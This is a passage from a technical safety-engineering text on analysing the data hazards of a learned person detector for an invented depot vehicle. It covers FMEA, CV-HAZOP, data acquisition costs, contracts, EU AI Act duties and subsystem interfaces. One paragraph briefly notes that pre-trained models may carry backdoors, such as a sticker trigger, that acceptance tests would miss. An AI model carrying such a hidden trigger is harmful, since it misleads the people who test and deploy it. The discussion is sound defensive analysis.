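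In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues built the list with a HAZOP rather than an FMEA because a HAZOP suits systems that analysts know little about at the start, and because its prompts, called guide words, stimulate ideas. They treated vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, reflects off objects and enters a camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. A "visual hazard" is anything that can cause information to be lost along the way. In MIL-STD-882E's terms, it would be a causal factor.

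They took seven locations from this model: light sources, the medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. They described these locations with 52 parameters and applied 17 guide words to each, which made 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. Some guide words are standard, such as "no" and "less", and others concern space or time, such as "behind" and "faster".

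At least three people examined each location. They thought of no problems for some combinations and several for others, and their first list had 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work took nine computer vision experts a year. Murschitz (2018) later gave a total of about 1,500 in *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*, and Carter and colleagues counted 1,469 entries in 2023.

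The table pairs some of the published entries with conditions at the depot.

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Problem in the checklist | Possible case at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | Strong light overexposes the objects it falls on | A lorry's headlamps wash out a worker in the lane |
| Medium, transparency | Less | Fog or haze hides distant objects | Mist in an outdoor lane delays detection |
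| Objects, reflectance | Close | The system takes a mirrored scene for a real one | A puddle reflects a person, and the detector puts them in the wrong place |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | Underexposure removes detail | A person crouching between two lamps becomes a dark patch |

The checklist would help the depot team find conditions it hadn't considered, such as the puddle. However, it was designed for judging test pictures, and most entries describe something that happens when a camera takes a picture. It doesn't predict what a model will learn if its training set contains no puddles. Carter and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, saying that analysts would still have to add the expected effect on the model and, if data become available, a probability.

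### What the checklist found in existing data sets

The checklist has at least been applied to real data. <br>

Six vision experts applied the list to stereo vision, in which a program works out distances by comparing two pictures taken side by side. They judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and 552 not applicable, and could not decide on the other 106 from the pictures alone. They then searched three published test sets for the relevant hazards.

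| Test set | Pairs of pictures | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

KITTI has more than eight times as many pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards, which supports the argument against judging a set by its size. All three sets lacked many of the effects caused by multiple light sources, the medium or the sensor.

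To check whether the hazards mattered, Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms and compared the error rate in the areas the experts had marked with the rate over the whole picture. For every algorithm and test set, the error rate in the marked areas was higher, at 1.05 to 2.23 times the whole-picture rate. Boxes of the same size in random positions gave about the same rate as the whole picture, so the size of the marked areas did not explain the difference.

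The KITTI results were erratic because the correct distances came from a laser scanner, which had trouble with many of the same things as the cameras, including reflections and very dark materials. The scanner supplied correct distances for 46 per cent of all pixels but only 37 per cent of those in the marked areas. If the depot company labelled its pictures with a laser scanner, it could lack labels for people in dark overalls, who may also be the hardest for the detector to recognise.

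Two years later, the same group reported in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) that different analysts could read the same generic entry in considerably different ways. They therefore rewrote the relevant entries as 117 specific descriptions of what a stereo test picture should show. They found 48 of these hazards across five families of data sets, while 50 appeared in none of the sets. The missing hazards included dried mud on one lens and a cloud of pollen or small leaves. Pictures with hazards were again more common among those that were difficult for the algorithms.

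In this exercise, one suitable picture was usually enough to count a hazard as covered. Zendel and colleagues caution that representative statistics need more than one example of each hazard. The depot team could count "person crouching at night" as covered after finding a single picture, but would still need 2,995 test encounters to check the required miss rate.

Later work used the checklist to plan new data. *WildDash* describes a driving data set designed around visual hazards. The data set's metadata record which hazards appear in each test case, so a developer can score robustness to each hazard separately. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023) also presents the checklist as a way to plan data sets, compare them and find gaps. Both are useful precedents for the depot's test set, but neither shows how a gap in training data affects a detector.

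### Three rows for the depot

The depot team now fills in its own table. In the second row, "position" means where the person is on the floor, which the detector reports so that the brakes can act in time.

| Data fault | Effect on the model | System hazard | Severity | Detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures of people crouching at night from vehicle height | The detector may treat a crouching person as a parcel or a shadow; assume a miss until tests show otherwise | The vehicle moves towards the person and no signal reaches the brakes | 1 Catastrophic | Check the filming plan, then search the metadata for posture, light and camera height together | Stage such encounters for the training and test sets; keep the vehicle out of the affected lanes at night until it passes the test |
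| Labels place people one metre farther from the vehicle than they were | The detector learns to report people one metre too far away | The vehicle brakes too late to stop before reaching the person | 1 Catastrophic | Photograph people on measured floor marks and compare the labels with the measurements | Correct the labels in all three sets, retrain and retest; set a limit on label position error |
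| All footage comes from one depot | The detector may rely on that depot's floor, lamps or work clothes, and miss people elsewhere | At another depot, the vehicle moves towards a person and no signal reaches the brakes | 1 Catastrophic | Check the sites in the source plan; test the trained detector on pictures from another depot | Film at other depots, or restrict the vehicle to the filmed one and require a new test before it moves |

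All three rows have the same severity because each fault can lead to a fatal collision. The team therefore can't prioritize the faults by severity and has to consider how likely each one is and whether anyone would notice it.

By that standard, the label error is the most deceptive. If a miscalibrated camera shifts the labels in the training set, it will probably shift those in the test set too. The detector's reports will then agree with the wrong labels, so the error won't lower the test score. A bigger test set with the same label error would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. To expose the error, the team would need an independent measurement, even if only with a tape measure.

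The direction of the error matters too. Labels that put people a metre too close would make the vehicle brake early, which is inconvenient but less dangerous. Labels that are wrong by a metre sideways could place a person in the next lane when they are actually in the vehicle's path. Random errors in both directions would partly cancel out during training, though the detector's reports would probably become less precise. The team should record the direction and pattern of the error as well as its size. The traffic-sign example allowed position errors of up to 1.2 metres, so the same limit at the depot would not catch this fault.

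Having footage from only one depot may be harmless if the vehicle never works anywhere else, and collecting pictures from other sites might be a poor use of the budget. But the row should stay in the table, because the company could move the vehicle or replace the depot's old yellow lamps with white ones, and the footage would then no longer match the detector's working conditions.

Analysts normally use an FMEA to consider one failure at a time, so separate entries for posture and light could both look complete and still miss the gap in the first row. The entry has to name the combination of posture and light, as in the PHA.

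### Two broader approaches

Carter and colleagues say that other techniques may suit some programmes better, and mention the data safety assurance levels of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025) sets out a process for all safety-related data, including maps, configuration files and maintenance records. It accepts that data cannot harm anyone by themselves, but cites accidents in which wrong or misused data may have played a part, such as an aircraft trying to take off from the wrong runway.

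The process has four phases: the team establishes the context, identifies risks, analyses them, and evaluates and treats them. The team starts by listing data artefacts (items or collections of data) and links each risk to an artefact and one of its properties. At the depot, one artefact might be the set of position labels, and the relevant property would be accuracy. For the test set, completeness would matter more.

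The team then gives each risk a data safety assurance level, which indicates how rigorously the team must demonstrate the property. This level is roughly the data equivalent of the level of rigor for software. Under the guidance, confidence in the evidence should be proportionate to how much the data contributes to the system's hazards, so the position labels would need much stronger evidence than the records used for invoicing.

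The guidance also covers hazards that arise when a system misuses correct data. Its example is a ship's chart display on which small features disappear when the navigator zooms out. The depot could have a similar problem if labellers correctly marked distant crouching people but the training program discarded every box below a certain size. Counting the delivered labels would not reveal that the detector had never learned from those examples.

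According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Initiative* page, version 4.0 came out in three volumes in February 2026. The description above follows version 3.7, so a contract should name the edition it requires.

The second approach, from Qualcomm, is for driving data. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) base their framework on ISO/PAS 8800, the road vehicle specification behind the traffic-sign example. They follow a data set through collection, labelling, curation and maintenance, and set measurable limits for its desired properties. They then link each safety requirement on the AI to a measure of the data and to evidence that the data meet it.

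The framework also includes a "data flywheel", in which developers find wrong predictions or labels after a system enters service, correct the labels, retrain the model and deploy it again. This could expose gaps that nobody predicted, but only if someone notices the errors. At the depot, the company could save the pictures whenever the laser scanner stops the vehicle but the detector has found nobody. If both devices miss a person who then steps aside, there may be no record of the event. Each retrained detector is also a design change, so the team must update the hazard analyses before the new version goes into use.

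The approaches overlap, but each tends to bring out different faults.

| Approach | Where the analyst starts | A depot fault it is well placed to find | What still needs other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data FMEA | Attributes, sources and samples, with the system's hazards | A missing condition that could lead to a fatal collision | Thinking of the attributes and combinations to list |
| CV-HAZOP | The path of light and information through the vision system | A reflection in a puddle or mud on the lens | Labelling mistakes, supplier problems and the severity of each effect |
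| Data Safety Guidance | Every data artefact that bears on safety | An out-of-date map that sends the vehicle down a closed lane | The particular pictures that a detector needs |
| Driving data-set framework | The life cycle of the data set and measures of its quality | A relabelling error introduced during an update | Errors in use that nobody notices |

The depot team doesn't need to run all four in full. The FMEA table is the best place to keep the results, because it connects each fault to a hazard. The team could spend a day or two reviewing the relevant CV-HAZOP entries to find missing conditions, use the Club's list of artefacts to check data other than the pictures, and use the life-cycle checks when it updates the detector.

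### How good the evidence is

The 2023 proposal is sensibly structured but untested. Carter and colleagues present it to start a discussion and invite additions. Their example table comes from CV-HAZOP, so it doesn't show whether analysts can complete a data FMEA for a real programme, whether two teams would produce similar tables, or whether the results would change what data anyone collects.

Later work provides some indirect support. Torc has published an FMEA for machine learning and notes that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls for acceptable data in training and testing. Abbaspour and colleagues work through a case in which safety analysis leads to data set requirements. These examples suggest developers can use such methods, but do not measure how many dangerous data gaps the 2023 method would catch.

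The CV-HAZOP studies are the best evidence in this group because they compare the experts' judgements with measured errors. But they support only the narrower claim that people can identify pictures likely to cause errors. The six algorithms in the original study were hand-designed and did not learn from examples, so their errors could not have come from gaps in training data. The 2017 study included a neural network, but like the original study, it measured how difficult the test pictures were. It did not test the effect of removing similar pictures from training.

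### Testing the predicted effect

The column for the effect on the model is the hardest to complete. An engineer can usually work out what happens when a valve sticks shut, but nobody can be as sure what a detector will do if its training data has no examples of people crouching at night. It may still recognise them from what it learned about people crouching by day and standing at night, or it may classify them all as parcels. The same visual hazards affected the stereo algorithms to different degrees. On Middlebury 2006, the error rate in marked areas was 1.15 times the overall rate for one algorithm and 1.95 times for another.

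The team should therefore treat each predicted effect as a hypothesis and assume the dangerous outcome until it has evidence. Developers can get evidence from an ablation test, in which they remove one kind of picture from the training set, retrain the model and compare the results.

Suppose the depot company has many pictures of people crouching by day. With these pictures in the training set, the detector misses 2 of 1,000 such people in the validation set, but it misses 60 after the developers remove the pictures and retrain it. That would be strong evidence that the detector depends on training pictures of that posture. If it missed only 3 after retraining, the difference could easily be chance.

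A smaller training set might make the detector worse whichever pictures the developers removed, so they also need a version for comparison, which they can train after removing the same number of pictures at random. They should train each version several times, since training usually starts from random values and two runs on the same pictures can produce different detectors. They should compare the versions on the validation set and keep the test set for the final check.

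An ablation test can't directly settle the first row, because the company has no pictures of people crouching at night to remove or to test with. The daytime result is only a substitute. If the detector misses crouching people by day after training without them, the team has good reason to expect trouble at night, but if it finds them, it could still fail in the dark. A small pilot would be more informative. The crew could film perhaps 20 people crouching in several dark lanes, and the developers could measure the detector's misses on some of them before and after adding the others to the training set.

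To test the effect of the label error, developers can move the labels in a copy of the training set and retrain the detector. Random errors of different sizes would be more useful than a constant one-metre shift, which would probably just produce an error of roughly one metre. The developers could compare the detector's position reports with measured positions, rather than the altered labels, to find how large the label errors can get before the reports are too inaccurate for safe braking. They could then use that result to set the limit on label error in their data requirements.

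The footage from one depot needs a different test. If the company has footage from several depots, the developers can leave out one depot at a time, train on the rest and test on the one they left out. If it has footage from only one, they need at least a small sample from another, because a random split of the original footage would produce training and test sets that are too alike.

These tests need a model and some data, so they come after the first pass of the data hazard assessment. They can still influence which data the company buys later if it starts with a small pilot set and holds back part of its budget. The results apply to the type of model the developers tested, so a change of model is a reason to repeat the tests. If a detector performs well in a condition without training pictures of it, the company may decide to buy fewer of those pictures. The company still needs the test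 encounters, because the miss rate in that condition remains a safety requirement.

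## Justifying which data to acquire

The data hazard assessment leaves the depot team with a ranked list of gaps, and filling each one costs money. Green's 2023 slide has the RHA and the FHA justify the purchase, but it does not describe what the justification contains. A short record is enough if someone writes it before placing the order and connects the purchase to a hazard. (The depot and its figures are invented.)

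### What the record contains

| Entry | Depot record for people crouching at night |
|---|---|
| Hazard served | The vehicle moves towards a person crouching at night and no signal reaches the brakes; severity 1 |
| Requirement met | The detector misses no more than 1 in 1,000 people in this condition |
| Why this source | The crew stages scenes in the depot's own lanes and films them with the vehicle's camera, because ordinary work supplies only about 100 cases a year |
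| Why this amount | 2,995 test encounters, from the calculation in the RHA; a provisional number for training, which a pilot will revise |
| What remains uncovered | Crouching at night in rain; lanes the crew did not visit; people who don't know that a camera is filming them |
| Who accepts the remainder | The person with authority to accept the risk, with a signature and a date |

The manager who signs the last row is accepting a risk, so the team has to express the shortage of pictures as a risk. Suppose that five of the 100 people who crouch at night each year do so in rain. The team has no pictures of such people, so it assumes that the detector misses all five. If the laser scanner fails in 1 encounter in 1,000, the gap adds one uncaught miss every 200 years, which is half of the company's tolerance of one every 100 years. If the scanner doesn't work in rain, the gap adds five uncaught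 misses a year. The manager needs to see both figures before signing.

The reasons for the source and the amount are harder to judge. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation, proposes organising them under three principles. The data must be relevant to the intended application, so overhead footage of the depot is unsuitable however much of it there is. They must have integrity, which missing features, poor security or bad labels, such as those that put people a metre too far away, would undermine. They must also be sufficient and complete, so that developers have enough to train and test the model across its whole working range.

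Adelard's working range includes accidents and the failure of other components. The depot's six test conditions do not include a failed lamp or a scratched lens, so the team should either add pictures taken with these faults or list the faults in the remainder.

The principles give a reviewer a good order in which to ask questions, but they set no threshold for acceptance. Adelard, a consultancy, took the approach from nuclear engineering, where engineers face a similar problem when they argue from a component's record in earlier use. It also recommends more research into how the principles apply to training and test data. Its report is non-binding advice to the regulator.

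### Where the data could come from

The company has six options, and it makes sense to consider them in the order below, from using what it already has to doing without.

| Option | When it suits | Use at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | The company holds data from the right sensor and conditions | Overhead footage for counting how often people cross the lanes |
| Record ordinary work | The condition is common | People walking in daylight |
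| Stage | The condition is rare but people can act it out safely | People crouching at night |
| Simulate | Staging would be dangerous, or real pictures need a supplement | A person stepping out just ahead of a moving vehicle |
| Buy | Someone else has filmed the condition and can document how | Training pictures of people in many kinds of clothing |
| Change the design | No source is good enough, or the data cost more than another control | Keeping the vehicle out of unlit lanes at night |

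The order of simulation and buying could be reversed. Bought pictures are real but come from somewhere else, whereas a simulation can imitate this depot, but only approximately. Adelard observes that commercial and open-source datasets cover a broad range of inputs, but the proportions of those inputs are unlikely to match the planned application. A buyer may have to select a suitable part of the dataset, which is easier if the seller says where the pictures came from.

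The design change comes last only because the team has already considered a fence and a lower speed by this stage. Now that it has prices, it should reconsider design changes. A company that thought lighting a lane was too expensive may change its mind after seeing a quotation for filming people in the dark.

### The price of a rare condition

Filming and labelling an encounter during ordinary driving costs $5. A staged encounter costs $60, because the company must pay actors and close a lane. Crouching at night makes up 1 per cent of encounters, so the company would have to label about 299,500 encounters from ordinary driving to find 2,995 cases.

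| Method | Encounters to label | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 299,500 | $5 | $1,497,500 |
| Staged scenes | 2,995 | $60 | $179,700 |

Staging costs about an eighth as much. The figure for ordinary driving is also an average, so about half the time 299,500 encounters would contain fewer than 2,995 useful ones. The company would need roughly 308,600 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding enough.

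A staged encounter costs 12 times as much as an ordinary one, so ordinary driving is cheaper whenever the condition is present in more than one encounter in 12 (about 8.3 per cent). Daylight is far more common than that, and 2,995 daylight encounters would cost $14,975.

The comparison is a little unfair to ordinary driving because it includes daytime encounters, which a company looking for people crouching at night would not film. If a fifth of encounters happened at night, crouching would make up 5 per cent of those night encounters. Filming only at night would reduce the number to 59,900 and the cost to $299,500. Staging would still be cheaper, but the saving would no longer be large enough for the company to ignore the loss of realism.

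The test plan also affects the price. If the team allows one miss, it needs 4,742 staged encounters, which cost $284,520. That is $104,820 more than a plan that allows no misses, but it gives a detector ten times better than required a 92 per cent chance of passing in this condition, up from 74 per cent. The team should record which plan the company is paying for before testing starts, because nobody can choose between them fairly after seeing the results.

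### What staged and simulated scenes lose

A staged scene can differ from real operation in ways that make people easier to detect. The crew brings lamps, clears away stray freight and films when the lane is quiet. For safety, the driver probably drives slowly and stops well short of the person. Real workers crouch behind a wheel with a pallet in front of them, in overalls stained the colour of the floor.

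Staged footage can also teach the detector to rely on the wrong feature. Adelard describes a hypothetical model that should find anomalies in medical scans but learns to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive examples. At the depot, if every crouching person in the training set appears beside the crew's traffic cones, the detector may learn to detect the cones instead. The crew can guard against this by also filming the same lane and cones with nobody there, and with people standing.

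It also helps if the crew gives actors a parcel to pick up or a tyre to check, and lets them choose where to kneel, instead of asking them to crouch. The crew can film in the depot's ordinary light, with the usual clutter. All this might raise the price above $60, but a cheap quotation may mean the crew plans to repeat one easy scene.

The company should keep every natural case it can find and report those results separately. If the detector finds all 100 people in a year of natural cases, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is below about 3 per cent, which is 30 times the limit. But if the detector misses five of the 100 after finding everyone in the staged test, the staged scenes were too easy.

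When live data are scarce, Nagy, the Navy engineer behind the 14 tasks for learned functions, recommends meeting the needs of testing first, and possibly reserving all the data for it. This is sensible for the depot because unrealistic training pictures may do little harm if the final test is realistic, but an unrealistic test can fail to show that a detector is dangerous.

The same problem is worse with simulated pictures. Nagy reports that synthetic data without realistic background noise are a main cause of poor performance in use, but gives no measurements. Adelard points out that even detailed simulations simplify, and that developers have a limited understanding of how small changes in the data affect the model. It would accept simulated data as a supplement to other sources, but doubts that anyone could be very confident in a model trained only on simulations. By the same reasoning,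 the depot team should not count simulated encounters towards the 2,995 unless it has shown that the detector misses real and simulated people at similar rates.

### How many rare cases to put in the training set

If the developers train on 10,000 encounters in their natural proportions, only about 100 will show someone crouching at night. Adelard suggests including more examples of the inputs where a failure would be most hazardous. Its example is a system that monitors a plant for leaks, where leaks might be far more common in the training data than in the plant.

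However, a detector trained on too many examples of crouching people may start to report dark parcels as people. A false report is only a marginal hazard at the depot, so adding the examples is probably worthwhile, but the team should measure the rate of false reports on the validation set.

Similarly, the overall miss rate on a test set with equal numbers in each condition is not the rate to expect at the depot, because people crouching at night appear in a sixth of the test encounters but only a hundredth of the real ones. To estimate the depot's rate, the team must weight each condition's miss rate by how often that condition occurs there.

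### Putting the requirements in the contract

In a United States defence contract, the contract data requirements list (CDRL) names the documents and other data that the contractor must deliver. Nagy and colleagues listed how to word contracts for AI as an open question in 2021, and Nagy offered an answer the next year. Contracts commonly require a software development plan, but attempts to standardise its contents failed because they were not flexible enough. Nagy prefers a separate AI Development Plan consisting of five documents.

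| Document | What the contractor reports | What the depot company should look for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Justification Report | Why the function needs a learned algorithm and so much autonomy | Why a slower vehicle that stops for everything would not do |
| Best Practices Report | How the data represent the operation, and how many use cases became data requirements | A data requirement for each condition in the PHA |
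| Measurement Report | Whether the contents of the training set match the requirements in importance and proportion | Crouching at night near the top of the list |
| Test and Evaluation Readiness Report | How the contractor sets test data aside and tracks versions | The name of the person who holds the test set |
| Missing and Sparse Class Tables | Required and actual amounts for each class | 2,995 encounters required, and the number delivered |

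Nagy uses "missing" for an input that doesn't arrive because of a fault, and "sparse" for a gap that occurs even though the sensor is working. The tables therefore also cover what the model will have to handle in use. For the depot, that might include pictures from a camera with mud over half the lens.

Each required amount in Nagy's tables has a tolerance above and below it. That suits training data, where the amount is an estimate. For test data, the tolerance should only be above the required amount. With a tolerance of 20 per cent below it, a supplier could deliver as few as 2,396 encounters, and a detector at the limit would then have a 9 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

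The five documents are reports about data, and a contractor could deliver all of them without supplying any pictures. The depot company should therefore list the pictures, labels, metadata and labelling instructions as separate deliverables. It also needs the right to correct the labels and to show everything to an outside reviewer. It should pay per accepted encounter, because a supplier paid per frame has a reason to film one person for a long time.

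The contract should also allow for later purchases. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Novak (2021) warns that conditions in use tend to drift away from the training data, so programmes must plan to detect the change, acquire newer data and retrain. New lamps or uniforms could cause such drift at the depot. An option to buy another 500 encounters at an agreed price costs little to include at the start.

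### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some developers to do much of this. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data behind high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Developers must manage their training, validation and test sets with attention to:

- design choices, and the assumptions about what the data measure and represent
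- how they collected the data and where the data came from
- preparation, such as labelling and cleaning
- whether the data sets they need are available, large enough and suitable
- biases that could affect health and safety, infringe fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination
- gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them.

The data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for their purpose. They must also reflect the particular setting where people will use the system, so pictures from a depot in another climate might not be enough. For personal data, the developers must consider why it was originally collected, which could matter for the depot's overhead footage if the company recorded it for security.

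These duties overlap with the justification record, particularly on the amount of data and the gaps in it. But Article 10 does not itself require anyone to link a data set to a hazard or to sign for what remains uncovered, so complying with it alone would leave those two entries in the record blank.

The duties do not apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the later date applies to Section A of Annex I.

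The distinction matters for the depot vehicle because it would probably count as machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the amending law moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to Section B products, and Article 10 is not among them, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will instead go into the Machinery Regulation. That regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper. A company planning to sell the vehicle in Europe should look there for its data duties. The AI Act does not cover a vehicle used exclusively for military purposes.

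### Models whose training data nobody can inspect

The depot company may not get to choose the first few million pictures its model is trained on. Adelard notes that most commercial machine learning starts from a pre-trained model, which developers then train further on data from their own application. Starting from a pre-trained model usually improves performance, especially when developers have few pictures of their own. But many such models come without a record of their code or training data, and someone may have built in a backdoor, by accident or on purpose, that makes the model misbehave in specific circumstances.

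Adelard expects a buyer to have enough detail about the training data and the ODD to show that the data are relevant. A supplier who won't release the pictures can still answer the questions in the PHA checklist, and a few more:

- Which public data sets did the training use?
- How many different people appeared in each of the supplier's tests, and what counted as a miss?
- Will the supplier keep the delivered version fixed and announce any change?

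The company asks the supplier about public data sets because testing the model on public pictures that the supplier used for training would make the result look better than it should. A test set that the company filmed itself and never released avoids this problem.

Such a test can replace much of what the supplier withholds. The calculation behind the 2,995 encounters does not depend on how the model learned, so if a detector misses nobody in them, the evidence for its miss rate is as strong as it would be for a detector the company had trained from the beginning. That evidence covers only the conditions in the test. For example, the test will not reveal a backdoor that responds to a particular sticker on a jacket if no actor wears the sticker. Without the training data, the team also has less idea which untested conditions to worry about.

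Two models can pass the same test and still perform differently on other data. Novak describes work at Google in which 50 versions of an image recognition model all did well on the ordinary test but varied widely on harder pictures. A supplier's update therefore counts as a new model. The company can test it on the same set without paying for new scenes, as long as the supplier hasn't seen the pictures or tuned the update to the results.

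Adelard considers that pre-trained models may be acceptable where the benefits outweigh the risks, particularly in lower-hazard applications. The depot detector is not a lower-hazard application. If it is the only protection against a fatal collision and the supplier will not describe the training data, the company should refuse the model. It should also refuse a model whose supplier reserves the right to change it without notice, because the company would not know when its test results stopped applying.

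The alternative is to confine the function so that its errors matter less. Adelard suggests limiting a model's outputs to values known to be safe. On the vehicle, the rule that the detector cannot overrule the scanner does this, but it isn't enough. If the team gives the detector no credit, the scanner's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 leaves ten uncaught misses a year. The company would also have to slow the vehicle down or fence the lanes, and might then have little reason to buy the detector.

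Some models output a confidence score with each result. Adelard finds little evidence that these scores correspond to the probability that the result is correct, and advises against relying on them in operation, for example to catch errors.

### Checking the delivery

When the pictures arrive, the team compares them with the record. A good place to start is a data sheet, in which the supplier answers standard questions about why and how the data set was made, what it contains and what it is unsuitable for. These answers are unverified, so the team should check them against the metadata and a sample of pictures.

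Next, the team counts what was delivered. Nagy's paired tables of required and actual amounts reveal simple shortages. His Training Set Alignment Test is meant to detect wrong priorities by comparing how important each attribute is with how often it occurs. A data set can pass this test and still have the gap the company paid to fill. Suppose the experts rank night first and crouching second, and the delivery contains 40,000 night pictures and 30,000 of people crouching, all of them by day. The rankings agree perfectly, but no picture shows a person crouching at night. The team can prevent this by ranking "crouching at night" as a separate attribute.

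Nagy also suggests that the team set green, yellow and red zones in advance for the proportion of each class in a delivery. A class in the green zone needs only the ordinary evidence. One in yellow needs an argument that the model can still handle the unexpected, and one in red also needs a plan for supervising the model in use. The scheme discourages people from quietly lowering a requirement, because a poor delivery creates more work for the contractor.

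*Boxing Clever*, a 2018 paper by Ashmore and Hill, offers simple geometric ways to examine how densely the examples fill the range of possible inputs and to detect later inputs that fall outside that range. As with the alignment test, the depot team would first have to describe each picture by measurements such as brightness and distance.

Statistical tests can reveal differences that nobody thought to count. The team takes the delivered pictures and a sample from the vehicle's own camera, reduces each picture to a short list of numbers, and tests whether both groups could have come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (2018) compared such methods and noted that no best practice yet existed for complex data such as images. The team should run the test within one condition at a time. The delivery deliberately contains more people crouching at night than ordinary traffic does, so comparing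 the two as a whole would raise an alarm even if every picture were perfect. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the groups match, particularly with a small sample.

Labels need a different check. If someone examines 299 randomly chosen training labels and finds no mistakes, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of all the training labels are wrong. The company must draw the sample itself, and should draw a separate one for each condition that matters.

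A label error rate of 1 per cent is far too high for the test set. A detector whose miss rate was at the limit would miss about three people in 2,995 encounters, while about 30 of the labels would be wrong. If the labeller and the detector both overlooked a worker in the dark, the test would record no miss. Two people should therefore label every test encounter separately and resolve any disagreements before the test.

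The last check is whether the test data are independent. Nagy suggests using a blockchain to record who has had access to them. At a depot, a locked folder and a colleague outside the development team would probably be enough. The depot company should also have the test scenes filmed on other nights, with other actors and preferably by another crew, because Adelard warns that a test on part of a divided data set will not reveal faults that both parts share.

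### Signs that the justification came after the purchase

A manager who has already bought a data set may ask the safety team to justify it. The resulting document can look much like the record above, but some features tend to give it away:

- It has a later date than the purchase order, or cites hazards that the team identified only afterwards.
- The required amount is exactly what the supplier sells, such as 100,000 frames, with no calculation behind it.
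- The list of dangerous conditions matches the supplier's brochure and omits conditions in the PHA.
- It mentions no rejected source and no price for an alternative.
- Nothing remains uncovered, so nobody has had to accept anything.
- The acceptance limits sit just below what the delivered set achieved.

None of these proves much by itself, since a sensible team may happen to need a round number. Dates are the easiest to check, and a reviewer can ask for the version of the record that existed on the day of the order.

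A company in this position is better off admitting that the purchase came first. It can then treat the dataset as data it already owns, like the overhead footage, and compare it with the conditions in the PHA. Some of the data may turn out to be useful. The money spent on the rest is lost, and the remaining gaps need a new signed record before the company orders more data.

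## Subsystem hazard analysis of a trained model

Once the pictures have passed their checks, the developers train the detector, and the analysts have a real component to examine. In the subsystem hazard analysis (SSHA), they look for hazards that arise inside the detector and at the points where it exchanges data with the rest of the vehicle. (The depot and its figures are invented.)

### Where the subsystem begins and ends

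The analysts first decide what "the detector" includes. At the depot, it starts at the camera lens. Preprocessing software resizes each picture and adjusts its brightness. The model scores each possible person in the picture, and a threshold discards the low scores. A short rule combines the results from several frames, and the subsystem sends a message to the brake controller. A monitor may also check the pictures or the model for signs of trouble. Only the model is trained, but a mistake in any other part can make a well-trained model useless.

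At each interface, the analysts consider input that is corrupted, missing, late or out of range, and ask whether the training set contained anything like it.

| Interface | Corrupted | Missing | Late | Out of range | Did training cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to preprocessing | Mud covers part of the lens | The cable drops a frame | Frames queue while the processor is busy | Headlamps overexpose the picture | Mud and glare, if the training set includes them |
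| Preprocessing to model | An update swaps red and blue | Half the picture is blank | Resizing takes too long | Brightness runs to 255 where the model needs 0 to 1 | Probably not |
| Model to threshold | A memory fault alters a score | The model returns nothing | The result arrives after the next frame | A score is above 1 | No |
| Message to brakes | A wrong sign puts the person in the next lane | The message is lost | The message gives an old position | The distance is negative | No, because the fault occurs after the model has run |
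| Monitor to brakes | An alarm refers to the wrong frame | The monitor has stopped | The alarm comes too late to brake | The alarm code has no defined meaning | No |

The brake controller must distinguish an empty lane from a broken detector. If the detector sends a message only when it finds a person, a cut cable has the same effect as a clear lane. The detector should therefore send a message for every frame, and the vehicle should stop when messages no longer arrive.

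More training cannot help with pictures that arrive late, because even a sharp picture of an empty lane cannot show that a worker has crouched there since it was taken. The camera must timestamp each picture so that the brake controller can reject results from old pictures.

Swapped colours are harder to notice, because the detector may still find most people. One quick check is to run a few stored pictures through the preprocessing and the model at every start-up and compare the scores with recorded ones. The same picture should give the same scores, so a clear difference suggests a fault.

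### The Navy study's questions

Nagy and Sivapragasam, who tried the FHA on fictional package robots, also made three recommendations for the SSHA. Recommendation 4 is to describe the hazards in much the same table used for any other software. Recommendation 5 adds a "Focus" column to the table of level-of-rigor tasks, to group them by the kind of problem they address, and supplies six questions about corrupted interfaces. Recommendation 6 adds questions about how developers gather, organise and manage the training data.

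The interfaces in the study carry messages, database queries and calls between programs. The table below applies shortened versions of the six questions to a loose camera cable that blanks out bands of the picture.

| Question | Answer at the depot |
|---|---|
| 1 Would the corruption vary the data enough to require more training? | Yes, if the vehicle is to keep moving with banded pictures |
| 2 Would the training data become much more complex, or need other sources? | The set needs bands of several widths, across people as well as floor; the source stays the same |
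| 3 Will the developers consider these variations when they choose the algorithm? | They should compare the candidates on banded pictures as well as clean ones |
| 4 Would the amount of training data grow significantly? | Yes, because every condition now needs banded examples |
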